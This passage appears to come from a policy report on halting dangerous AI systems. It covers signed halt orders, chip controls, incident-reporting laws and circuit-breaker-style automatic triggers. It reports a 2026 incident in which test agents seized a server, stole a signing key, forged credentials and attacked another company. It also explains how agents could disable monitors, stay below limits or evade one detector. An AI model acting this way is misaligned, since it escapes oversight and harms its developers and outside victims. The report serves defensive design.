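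Under the House bill, the developer would confirm that it had obeyed the order, and the Department of Homeland Security would then check by audit, telemetry (data sent automatically from the system), on-site inspection or other forensic review. The bill sets no deadline for that check, so in a crisis lasting days, the order itself should set one and make the developer's confirmation provisional until then. An inspector can at most confirm that the known copies of the weights are secure and that the access logs have no unexplained downloads, and cannot prove that no other copy exists.

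### The 2025 proposals and the hardware available in 2026

Two papers from 2025 describe how governments could halt AI activities across many companies or countries. Barnett and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, graded possible controls by technical readiness. They gave high grades, meaning there is no technical obstacle, to inspecting data centres, tracking chip shipments and applying controls at the data centre, such as switching off chips or limiting the connections between them. They gave low grades, meaning that not even a working prototype exists, to monitoring through special hardware in the chips and monitoring through software. Most of the wider plans they examined depend on some controls with low grades.

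Even a control with a high technical grade is not ready to use until officials know where the chips are and have legal access and trained inspectors. The paper also lists a few emergency measures, such as finding the machines running a rogue AI and having cloud providers and online financial services check customers' identities so that the AI cannot easily rent more. The identity checks have to be routine before the emergency, because a provider cannot verify all its customers in a weekend.

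*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". It is meant more to prevent large training runs than to end a crisis, and very little of it would help against a model that already exists. Chips would have built-in limits on how much calculation they could do or how many could work together, and would need licences to run. Governments would keep a global register of chips, require sellers to identify buyers, and control exports and production.

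The paper's own figures show how little time there would be to build the system after an alarm. It mentions limits of 10²⁰ calculations per second for a cluster and 10²⁵ calculations for a whole training run. A cluster working at the first limit would reach the second in:

10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

At 40% of full speed, a run would take about 69 hours to cross the threshold. It could therefore begin and cross the threshold within a single crisis, so the register and the licences have to be in place before the crisis starts.

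As of early December 2026, the hardware controls closest to use can help locate chips but not stop them. Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of the annual defence bill, would require a way to check whether exported chips had reached forbidden destinations. Inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips could each satisfy this requirement. In the committee version that Rehman examined, it would apply no later than a year after enactment.

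The Semiconductor Industry Association has publicly questioned whether this is practical, calling the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do the tracking.

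Chips that an authority could switch off are further away. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding thousands of small circuits to each new chip, each of which would separately check for current permission and block essential operations without it. Ten thousand such circuits would need at most 400 million transistors, a small addition to chips that have tens of billions. The design is for future generations of chips, so those already in data centres would not have it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that improving a chip's security features can delay the whole chip, which manufacturers have strong reasons to avoid, so the paper also considers separate verification equipment.

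The length of each permission matters as much as the circuit. If permissions last 30 days, a chip could keep running for weeks after the authority stops renewing them. For a crisis lasting days, permissions would have to expire within hours, and the office issuing them would have to work without interruption. Until such chips are common, designers should plan to use controls data centres already have, such as stopping jobs and cutting network connections or power.

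### Whether a kill switch would be a gift to attackers

A mechanism that can halt a widely used model can also be used to attack everyone who relies on it. Criminals could use it for ransom, or a hostile state could turn off defenders' models just before attacking. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) states an extreme version of this objection in its title. The risk grows as AI takes over security work. OpenAI already uses AI systems to monitor other models, so a false order that stopped the monitors could leave dangerous models running unwatched.

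One reply is to authenticate every order with a digital signature, which is much safer than obeying an unexplained telephone call. The authority signs the order with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one word has been changed. The order also needs a serial number and an expiry time, or an attacker could record a genuine order and send it again months later.

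However, anyone who steals the key used to sign halt orders can forge one. On 13 July OpenAI's agents stole the signing key for one of the company's internal servers and forged administrator credentials that the server accepted. Keys for halt orders should therefore be kept on separate devices that no AI agent can reach. At least one way of carrying out the order should also be physical. The Washington Examiner piece describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. Data centre staff could still disconnect the network or the power if they can check the order on other equipment.

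Requiring several keys reduces the damage from one theft. Suppose five people hold keys, any three of them can issue an order, and an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key. If the thefts are independent, the attacker has about a 0.12% chance of getting at least three, compared with 5% for a single key. Sharing keys this way can also make genuine orders easier to issue. If each person has an 80% chance of being reachable within the hour, the chance of reaching at least three is 94%. Requiring all five would cut it to 33%. The protection against theft is weaker if everyone keeps their key on the same kind of device, because one flaw could then expose all five.

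Several keys can have the opposite effect if the system needs them to keep running. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes training runs that could begin only with several parties' signatures, and chips that would need a continuing supply of signed certificates. An attacker could stop those chips by blocking the renewals, without forging anything. If a system instead runs until someone orders it to stop, an attacker who wants the model to continue can try to block the order. Which design is better depends on whether a false halt or a failed one would do more harm.

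The remaining defence against theft is to avoid a single global switch. If each developer and data centre has separate controls, a thief who captures one can halt only part of the industry. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes a similar point about chips. If their designs varied, an attacker who broke one design would compromise only a fraction of them. But separate controls also make a genuine halt harder. If a model runs at four sites and each has an independent 95% chance of carrying out the order, the chance that all four do so is about 81%.

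These defences can be stricter at some rungs of the ladder than at others. A false order to pause a training run wastes about an hour of computing and causes some delay, so one authenticated engineer on the night shift should be enough to authorise a pause. Suspending a model that hospitals or network defenders use should take several keys. Releasing locked weights should too, since an attacker may want the model restored more than its owners do.

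## Getting the facts to the people who decide

An official cannot order a halt for a danger that nobody has reported. The first evidence usually appears in a developer's logs, where an engineer on duty may notice it. The engineer tells an incident manager, who tells the company's lawyers and executives, who decide whether to tell the government. The warning may then sit in an agency's inbox before a duty officer passes it to the official who can order a halt. If six people handle the warning and each keeps it for four hours, the official learns of the danger a day after the engineer did and receives a much shorter account of it.

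Most laws requiring AI developers to report were not written for emergencies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that California's law aims to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. It relies on companies to disclose that evidence and lets government bodies check the disclosures. That may suit a legislature, but an official in a crisis needs the evidence within hours and a plan for using it. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, warns that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous threshold.

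### Reporting clocks

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted incident reporting requirements.

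Three bills in the US House of Representatives would add federal reporting deadlines. Developers would report to the Department of Commerce under the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and to the Department of Homeland Security under the AI Kill Switch Act. The last three columns of the table show whether a report filed at each deadline would arrive in time, counting from when the developer learns of the incident.

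| Rule | Status | Deadline | Within 24 hours? | Within 72 hours? | Within 7 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only if injury is imminent | Only if injury is imminent | Only if injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only if injury is imminent | Yes | Yes |
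| FRONTIER Act | Bill, sent to committee in July 2026 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only if injury is imminent | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, drafted in June 2026 | 7 days, or sooner for an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm | Only if Commerce's rules require it | Only if Commerce's rules require it | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, drafted in July 2026 | 15 days | No | No | No |

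The EU and China have their own reporting deadlines. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, gave developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. Only the first deadline would get a report to officials within 72 hours. China's 2025 cybersecurity incident rules gave operators of critical infrastructure one hour and most others four hours. But those rules cover damage to networks and data, so a model could behave dangerously without triggering the duty to report. These are the deadlines as first issued, and they may have been amended since.

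When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53's limit as 15 days from the incident, but the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, counts from the developer's discovery of the incident. New York's wording is stricter. Its 72 hours begin when the developer either concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion.

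The July 2026 break-in shows why it matters when the reporting clock starts. If it had started on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the agents, a 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June and a seven-day report on 4 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face began. A 15-day report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the attack began. If the clock had started only on 20 July, when OpenAI realised what its agents had done, even a 24-hour report would not have been due before the day OpenAI told the public.

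The most urgent reports may also go to the wrong office. Under the FRONTIER Act, ordinary reports would go to the Commerce Department, whose Secretary could order a halt. But if death or serious injury were imminent, the developer's 24-hour report would go to a law enforcement agency, and the bill sets no deadline for that agency to tell Commerce. The state laws have a similar gap. A designer can close it by requiring the developer to copy the holder of the shutdown authority on every urgent report.

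### What counts as an incident

A short reporting deadline doesn't help if the law does not cover the event. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under that law, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York's law has the same condition, so its shorter deadline might not have helped either.

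Both states also count harm from a catastrophe, which New York defines as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The only ground in New York's law that does not depend on harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which an engineer would struggle to establish in the first hours.

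The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury condition for weight theft and loss of control. The AI Incident Reporting Act would go further and cover attempts to evade oversight, unauthorised access to other systems, and newly discovered abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons. It would also cover near misses that only luck kept from being worse.

Tests are difficult for any definition to handle. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes events that happen during structured testing, which is how the Hugging Face attack began. The AI Incident Reporting Act has a narrower exception. It applies only if the model is not in public use, the behaviour arises solely because a test was designed to provoke it, and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly once deployed. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking, but not the hacking of another company, so this exception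 probably would not have applied.

A wider definition now has some support in California. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state's recommendations included expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

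In a fast crisis, the duty to report should depend on events staff can observe. A rule could require developers to report whenever an agent acts outside the environment meant to contain it, someone copies weights without permission, a model disables its monitoring, or staff try to stop a system and fail. An engineer can often recognise these events within minutes, without estimating how many people might be hurt.

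### Faster channels

Even with a good reporting deadline, the developer still decides whether an incident has occurred. Other people can sometimes warn officials sooner, though each sees only part of the problem.

Evaluators who work inside a developer probably see the most. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

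Those terms suit published research better than an emergency. The agreement should allow an evaluator who finds something at 2 am to phone an official confidentially, before the company has reviewed any wording. Coverage is also limited, because six people cannot follow every experiment at a large company, and an evaluator with a narrow scope may have no access to the project that goes wrong.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed, independent organisation to assess their safety practices continuously, including for models used only internally. This verifier could see unredacted records and speak to staff. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours at most. It would send its regular reports to the government and the developer at the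 same time, and the public would get a redacted version within 30 days.

However, the 72 hours would start only when the verifier reaches its conclusion, which could follow a week of investigation. A designer could also require the verifier to warn officials as soon as it has a serious suspicion that it cannot rule out within a few hours. California has signed laws that set up a framework for such organisations and a registry of AI auditors, though the state is still implementing them.

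Employees may see the danger before anyone else, but fear losing their jobs if they report it. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. In a crisis, the witness could easily be someone the law leaves out, such as an engineer who finds agents' messages on a server they maintain. Protection should therefore depend on what a person reports rather than on their job. The state may pass staff reports to the governor or the federal government, but the reports are exempt from public records requests.

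Cloud providers can see which customers are renting machines, how heavily they use them and where network traffic goes. They usually cannot see what a model is doing, and their contracts may prevent them from publishing what they know about a customer. They can still raise concerns quickly, as Amazon did when its warning about Fable 5 reached the government within three days of the model's release. But that warning came from Amazon's own testing, which most providers would not have done.

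Victims see the damage on their own systems and are generally free to publish it, but they may not know which model caused it, as happened to Hugging Face in July. California's emergency services office, Cal OES, runs a confidential portal where developers and the public can file reports. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but only allows it to review the public's, so a victim's warning could go unread.

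Sending reports from victims and developers to the same office also helps officials connect them sooner. If OpenAI had told a government office in early July that its agents had reached the internet, an official who read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July could have called OpenAI that day, four days before the two companies made the connection themselves.

### What the first report should contain

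Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An official cannot tell from these items whether the danger is continuing. A first report needs six items, which should fit on one page. The table shows what OpenAI might have written on 5 July 2026, when responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server.

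| Item | What OpenAI might have reported |
|---|---|
| The model | The name and version of every model in the test, and whether the public can use any of them |
| The observed behaviour | Agents gained administrator-level control of a server and had earlier used it to exchange messages |
| Whether it continues | Not on that server, but agents may have another route to the internet |
| What staff have stopped | The server is offline and the cybersecurity tests are on hold; the models are still available for other work |
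| What is unknown | What the messages contained, and whether the agents entered any outside system |
| Contact | Two engineers on alternate 12-hour shifts, with direct telephone numbers |

An official with this report could have asked OpenAI to settle the unknowns before it resumed testing on 7 July. The official might also have judged the matter minor, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June, but someone outside the company would have had a chance to disagree before the attack.

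The developer should list what it does not know on a separate line, because an official may otherwise assume that anything left out is not a problem. Officials need to respond differently if the developer has not checked whether agents reached outside systems than if it has checked and found nothing. The developer should send updates at fixed times, perhaps every 12 hours, and say which of its earlier statements have turned out to be wrong.

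A developer's contact has to answer at night and be able to reach the engineers who can stop the model. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act would each make large developers register three contacts, but neither would require any of them to be available outside office hours.

### Protecting early reports without flooding officials

A company that reports within hours will get some facts wrong. Its lawyers may worry that the report will become evidence in a lawsuit, or that a regulator will treat an early mistake as a false statement. If so, they will advise waiting until the investigation is complete, which could take weeks.

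The AI Incident Reporting Act directs the Commerce Department to allow reports with incomplete facts and accept additions later. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use one to regulate or penalise that developer. Officials could still act on the report to prevent danger, and plaintiffs could still sue over the incident using other evidence. Developers that failed to report could face penalties of up to $2 million a day.

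That protection is probably broader than it needs to be. If a developer's report revealed weak safeguards, a regulator might be unable to use it to impose stricter rules on the company after the emergency. A narrower rule could protect first reports sent within 24 hours, including honest mistakes, but not knowing falsehoods or facts that the developer held back. The AI Kill Switch Act offers much less protection. It makes voluntary disclosure of a violation only one factor in setting the penalty, so a company deciding whether to report could not tell how much disclosure would help.

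The main objection to early, protected reporting is that developers will report everything and officials will miss the serious cases. Suppose twenty developers each send five reports a week. Reading them at half an hour each takes 50 hours. An office that answers at all hours already needs 168 hours of cover a week, so its staff have time to read them. Keeping officials alert is harder. If one report in 500 describes a real emergency, one such report arrives about every five weeks, and an official who has read 499 harmless reports may dismiss it.

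A simple rule would help the duty officer sort reports. The officer would telephone the contact at once if the behaviour was continuing, if it could affect anyone outside the company, or if an attempt to stop it had failed. If a company answered "unknown" on any of these points, the officer would treat the answer as yes. Other reports could wait until the next working day. This rule would still produce false alarms. Some companies might also learn to write "unknown" less often to avoid the call, so the office would need to check a sample of the reports it had set aside.

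Nobody outside government can yet say how many incident reports a broad reporting duty would produce. California's first anonymised summary of incident reports is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028. Until then, it is safer to start with a broad duty and narrow it if officials cannot keep up, because they can count unnecessary reports but may never learn what a narrow duty left out.

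## Setting automatic triggers, with evidence from stock market circuit breakers

Even with a 24-hour reporting deadline, a dangerous model can run for a day before an official hears of it. A circuit breaker removes that wait because it stops the activity without anyone having to file a report or make a decision. US stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988 and have rewritten them several times since, usually after they halted trading too early or didn't halt it at all.

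### How the US halts work

The market-wide rule uses the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of 500 large American companies. During trading hours, computers compare the index every second with its value at the previous day's close.

| Fall from the previous close | Length of the halt | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes | Before 3:25 pm, once a day |
| 13% | 15 minutes | Before 3:25 pm, once a day |
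| 20% | The rest of the day | At any time during trading |

If the index closed at 5,000 the day before, trading pauses when it falls to 4,650, pauses again at 4,350, and stops for the day at 4,000. After a 15-minute pause, each share's main exchange collects buy and sell orders and holds an auction to set the first new price.

The rule dates from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 companies, fell 22.6%. The next day, heavy selling halted trading in many individual shares, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating. Rumours spread that some of the clearinghouses, which settle trades, had failed. A presidential task force concluded that planned halts would be better than chaotic ones, according to *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission,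 the US markets regulator. The first version of the rule stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400.

The rules for single shares came from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow dropped about 9% in 13 minutes and recovered almost as fast, without reaching the 10% fall then needed to halt the market. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) reports that within 20 minutes traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the shares' starting prices. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades. Regulators then lowered the market-wide limits to their present levels and introduced halts for individual shares, which the exchanges began replacing with price bands in 2013.

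A price band is a range around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band, a share that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, the main exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction. The 15-second wait lets trading continue through a momentary shortage of buyers or sellers.

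### What happened when the halts came

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as fear of Covid-19 spread. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the market opening, including one on 16 March that came after one second. A panel of exchanges, with advisers from trading firms, reviewed all four halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The panel found that the exchanges had stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, that every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and that prices then became less erratic.

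The panel was judging its own members' system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but people also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The halts were never meant to reverse the decline, and the index still closed 12% down on 16 March.

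One part of the system was manual. The Chicago futures exchange, CME, learned of each halt by conference call and stopped trading about a minute later, by which time traders had exchanged about 4,400 contracts. That delay did little harm, but an AI halt that depends on someone at a cloud provider answering the telephone could be delayed much longer.

On 24 August 2015 the market-wide halt did not trigger because the published index understated the fall in share prices. Many shares had not yet started trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the opening, so the index provider used their closing prices from the previous Friday. The index fell only 5.2%, while a fund that tracks the same companies fell 7.8%, according to an SEC staff study reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Meanwhile, InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports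 that the price bands caused 1,278 separate pauses. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) says that inconsistencies in when and how the exchanges responded made matters worse. The index provider later switched to prices from all exchanges.

Limits can also go out of date. The 1988 rule set its limits in points, and as share prices rose, a 250-point fall went from 12% of the Dow to 4.5% in eight years. The exchanges raised the first limit to 350 points in 1997, but that was still too low. On 27 October 1997 the new limit halted trading after a fall of 4.54%, which the market had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. Most firms told the SEC staff that the halt was harmless but of little use. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage limits. A developer that caps its agents' outgoing data at a fixed number of gigabytes would have the same problem as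 it ran more agents.

South Korea's rule has had the most use recently. It halts trading for 20 minutes after an 8% fall that lasts more than a minute (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). It halted trading on 28 July 2026 and again the next day, which was at least the eighth time that year (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). The Chicago Fed, part of the US central bank, cites a principle from the late 1980s that halts should be rare. Monthly halts may mean that the limit is too tight, or that the market has a problem that a 20-minute halt cannot solve.

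### The magnet effect

In what economists call the magnet effect, traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. Their selling pushes prices down and brings the halt closer, which gives other traders a reason to sell too.

In the best-known case, China introduced a rule in January 2016 that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The limits were so close together that traders still holding shares after the first pause had good reason to sell at once. The rule closed the market on 4 and 7 January, and the authorities then abandoned it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to steady the market and contributed to volatility.

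The US evidence from 1997 supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. After the first halt on 27 October, traders knew that a second would end the day's trading early. S&P 500 shares then fell by 0.10% a minute, compared with 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt. Almost all the firms the SEC staff interviewed described a strong pull towards the limit that would trigger the second halt. But a magnet effect should make prices fall steadily faster as they near the limit, and this did not happen. The firms also could not separate the effect of the limit from the effect of losing the rest of the day's trading.

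*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with a circuit breaker. In the model, prices become much more volatile near the limit, which makes a halt more likely. The researchers' analysis of real trading supported this. They also concluded that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

The MWCB Working Group disagreed that traders rush to trade before the index reaches the US limits of 7% and 13%. It cited 11 March 2020, when the index fell 6.07% and then recovered, and 16 March, when it fell 12.18% without reaching the 13% limit. These counterexamples are useful but few, and most of the March halts came so soon after the opening that traders had little time to rush. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which would close the market for the day and so gives traders more reason to hurry.

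If the magnet effect is real, it is probably strongest when the halt will be long and people can predict it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests reducing the effect by basing the halt on how sharply prices are moving rather than on a fixed price.

An AI halt could cause a similar rush. Customers who expect to lose access to a model may run as many jobs as they can beforehand, and staff may copy a checkpoint to keep their project going. An AI agent that can read the limit could hurry to finish before the halt, or it could stay just below the limit for weeks, which a trader has no reason to do. The people bound by the rule should know it in advance, but the agents should not be able to read or change the current count. A short halt also gives everyone less reason to rush.

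### What Knight Capital lost without an automatic stop

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error that ran for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new system accidentally switched it on. While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to the market because it did not register that the customer orders had already been filled.

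From about 8:01 am, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and Knight's positions reached about $6.65 billion. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limit.

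Knight's engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers began running the old code too, which increased the losses. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, although it knew how to build automatic shutdowns and already had them for some of one trading group's strategies.

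OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they let the test continue after an alert. When an alert goes off, people have to decide under pressure whether the problem is serious enough to justify a stop, with incomplete facts and other work waiting. An automatic stop would have let both companies investigate while the system was off.

### Which AI signals could work

Stock market halts depend on a number that everyone can see, and no official decides whether to apply the limit. The pause is short and fixed in length, so traders know when and how the market will reopen.

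Some signs of AI danger can also be counted. The table lists three that a developer could use to trigger an automatic stop. The limits shown are only illustrative.

| Signal | Possible limit | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual outbound traffic | Any connection from a sealed test to an unapproved address, or data leaving a connected system at five times the normal rate | Agents send data through an approved server, or staff make a large legitimate transfer |
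| Agents exceeding their permissions | Any successful use of an account or machine that the task did not include | Staff set the permissions wrongly, or agents use stolen passwords and look authorised |
| Lost monitoring | No signal from the monitor for 30 seconds | A network fault interrupts the signal, or an attacker blocks it to force a halt |

Outside traffic works best as a trigger in a sandbox that should have no internet access, because the normal amount is zero and nobody has to argue about what counts as unusual. A rule that stopped OpenAI's test at the first unapproved connection could have halted it about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the rule would also have had to cover traffic leaving the internal server the agents were allowed to use.

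For systems that normally use the internet, a developer has to choose what to compare traffic with. A limit based on the previous five minutes, like the circuit breakers for single shares, catches a sudden surge but misses a slow increase. Comparing traffic with a fixed week from the previous month would catch the slow increase but also react to ordinary growth. Using both would cover more cases.

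Triggers based on permissions need to distinguish refused attempts from successful breaches. Agents often attempt things their software refuses, and halting them each time would make them useless. A successful breach is rarer and more serious, so a single one could trigger a halt. A developer could also stop a group of agents after, say, 50 refused attempts in a minute, because that many suggests they are looking for a way in.

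Lost monitoring is the most important of the three triggers against an AI system that resists control, because the system may disable its monitor first. The monitor should send a regular signal that everything is working, and the agents should halt if that signal stops. A safety system should never treat missing data as normal. In the 2015 failure, the index provider filled in missing prices with old ones, so the market looked healthier than it was.

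Unlike share prices, all three signals come from the developer's own computers, and the developer loses money when a halt occurs. A developer under pressure could raise a limit or switch off a counter without outsiders noticing. The holder of the shutdown authority should therefore receive an automatic notice of every halt and every change to a limit, and an independent evaluator should be able to test the counters.

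Many serious dangers require a human decision from the start because there is no usable number on which to base an automatic trigger. No meter measures how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether a model is deceiving its developer. Thieves who run stolen weights on their own computers send the developer no signal. The severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic agreed to develop after the Fable 5 dispute may produce a score, but people would assign it, so they could still disagree about it during a crisis.

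When a signal can be counted but is new, nobody knows the right limit yet. The exchanges behind the LULD Plan, which sets the price bands, have faced this problem with overnight trading. They proposed simple bands of 20% above and below two reference prices, and will use the data they collect to design better ones. The SEC approved the first stage in 2026. An AI developer could likewise start with a rough limit in its test environments and adjust it every few months.

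### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong about most of its alarms. Suppose that one day in 1,000 is truly dangerous. The detector catches 99% of dangerous days but also raises an alarm on 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 days there are 100 dangerous days and 99,900 safe ones, so:

- Real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
- Share of alarms that are real: 99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

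The false alarms outnumber the real ones because there are so many more safe days on which the detector can make a mistake.

Suppose the developer adds a second, equally good detector and halts the system only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both detect a dangerous day 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98% of the time. Both raise a false alarm on a safe day only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, or about 10 times in 99,900 safe days. The share of alarms that are real rises to 98 ÷ (98 + 10) ≈ 91%. But the pair misses about 2% of dangerous days instead of 1%.

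That result depends mostly on the two detectors misfiring independently. They may misfire together because they read the same faulty log, or because a software update changes the traffic they both measure. If the second detector has a 20% chance of misfiring whenever the first does, instead of 1%, the number of false alarms rises from 10 to about 200.

| Rule for halting | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Dangerous days missed |
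|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 99 | 999 | 9% | 1 |
| Both detectors, independent errors | 98 | 10 | 91% | 2 |
| Both detectors, errors that often coincide | 98 | 200 | 33% | 2 |
| Either detector, independent errors | About 100 | 1,988 | 5% | Almost none |

If the two detectors always misfired together, the second would remove no false alarms, and the share would fall back to 9%. Designers should therefore choose detectors that use different equipment, data and operators. A network meter at the edge of a data centre and a log of the agents' permissions are a better pair than two AI monitors built on the same model. The S&P 500's provider calculates the index separately in three data centres, yet the MWCB Working Group called it a single point of failure and recommended that another organisation run its own calculation.

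The example also depends on how common danger is, which nobody knows for AI. If only one day in 10,000 is dangerous, about 1% of a single detector's alarms are real. When two independent detectors both sound an alarm, it is real only about half the time. A developer can count false alarms in its records, but it may have to wait years to learn how many dangers it missed.

The two-detector rule halts agents only when both detectors trigger, so a hostile agent can prevent a halt by evading just one. A loss of monitoring should therefore be enough by itself to stop agents, even though this will cause some unnecessary halts.

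### When to automate the stop

An automatic stop makes sense when the harm could grow faster than people can respond, the signal can be counted, and a short halt does little damage. Tests of AI agents usually meet all three conditions. In the example above, a single detector would misfire between three and four times a year. If each false alarm stopped a test for four hours, the developer would lose only about 15 hours of testing a year. In a public service, that many false halts could interrupt hospitals, network defenders and other users. Requiring two independent detectors to agree would cut false halts to about one every 27 years, so it is a better choice there. The automatic response could also be milder, such as slowing the service or removing a tool.

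The stop should last long enough to bring the right people together. Fifteen minutes is enough for traders who are already at their desks. The attack on Hugging Face began late on a Friday evening in California, and a 15-minute stop would probably have ended before a senior engineer read the first message. Four hours would give the duty team time to find the cause and reach whoever can extend the halt.

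People should decide whether to extend an automatic halt beyond the first few hours, because the signal that triggered it isn't enough to base that decision on. Heavy outbound traffic, for example, may come from an escaping agent or a badly configured backup, and someone has to investigate to find out which. A longer halt also does more harm, which someone has to weigh against the danger of ending it. Whoever extends the halt should record the reason and set a new end time.

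The rule also has to specify what happens if nobody decides before the time runs out. Stock markets reopen, which is reasonable because trading is not dangerous in itself. An internal test of AI agents should stay off until a named person restarts it. A public service that people depend on may be better brought back in a restricted form, unless the alarm was triggered by a loss of monitoring and the monitoring is still down.

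A second alarm soon after a restart should lead to a longer stop. The US market allows each 15-minute halt only once a day, so a second fall past 7% does not stop trading again. That rule would be wrong for AI agents, because a second alarm suggests that the first repair did not work. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the July restart. A second alarm within 48 hours could have locked the test until someone outside the testing team had reviewed it. That could have kept the agents off the internet for the three days before the attack.

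## Choosing who can give the order, and who stands in for them

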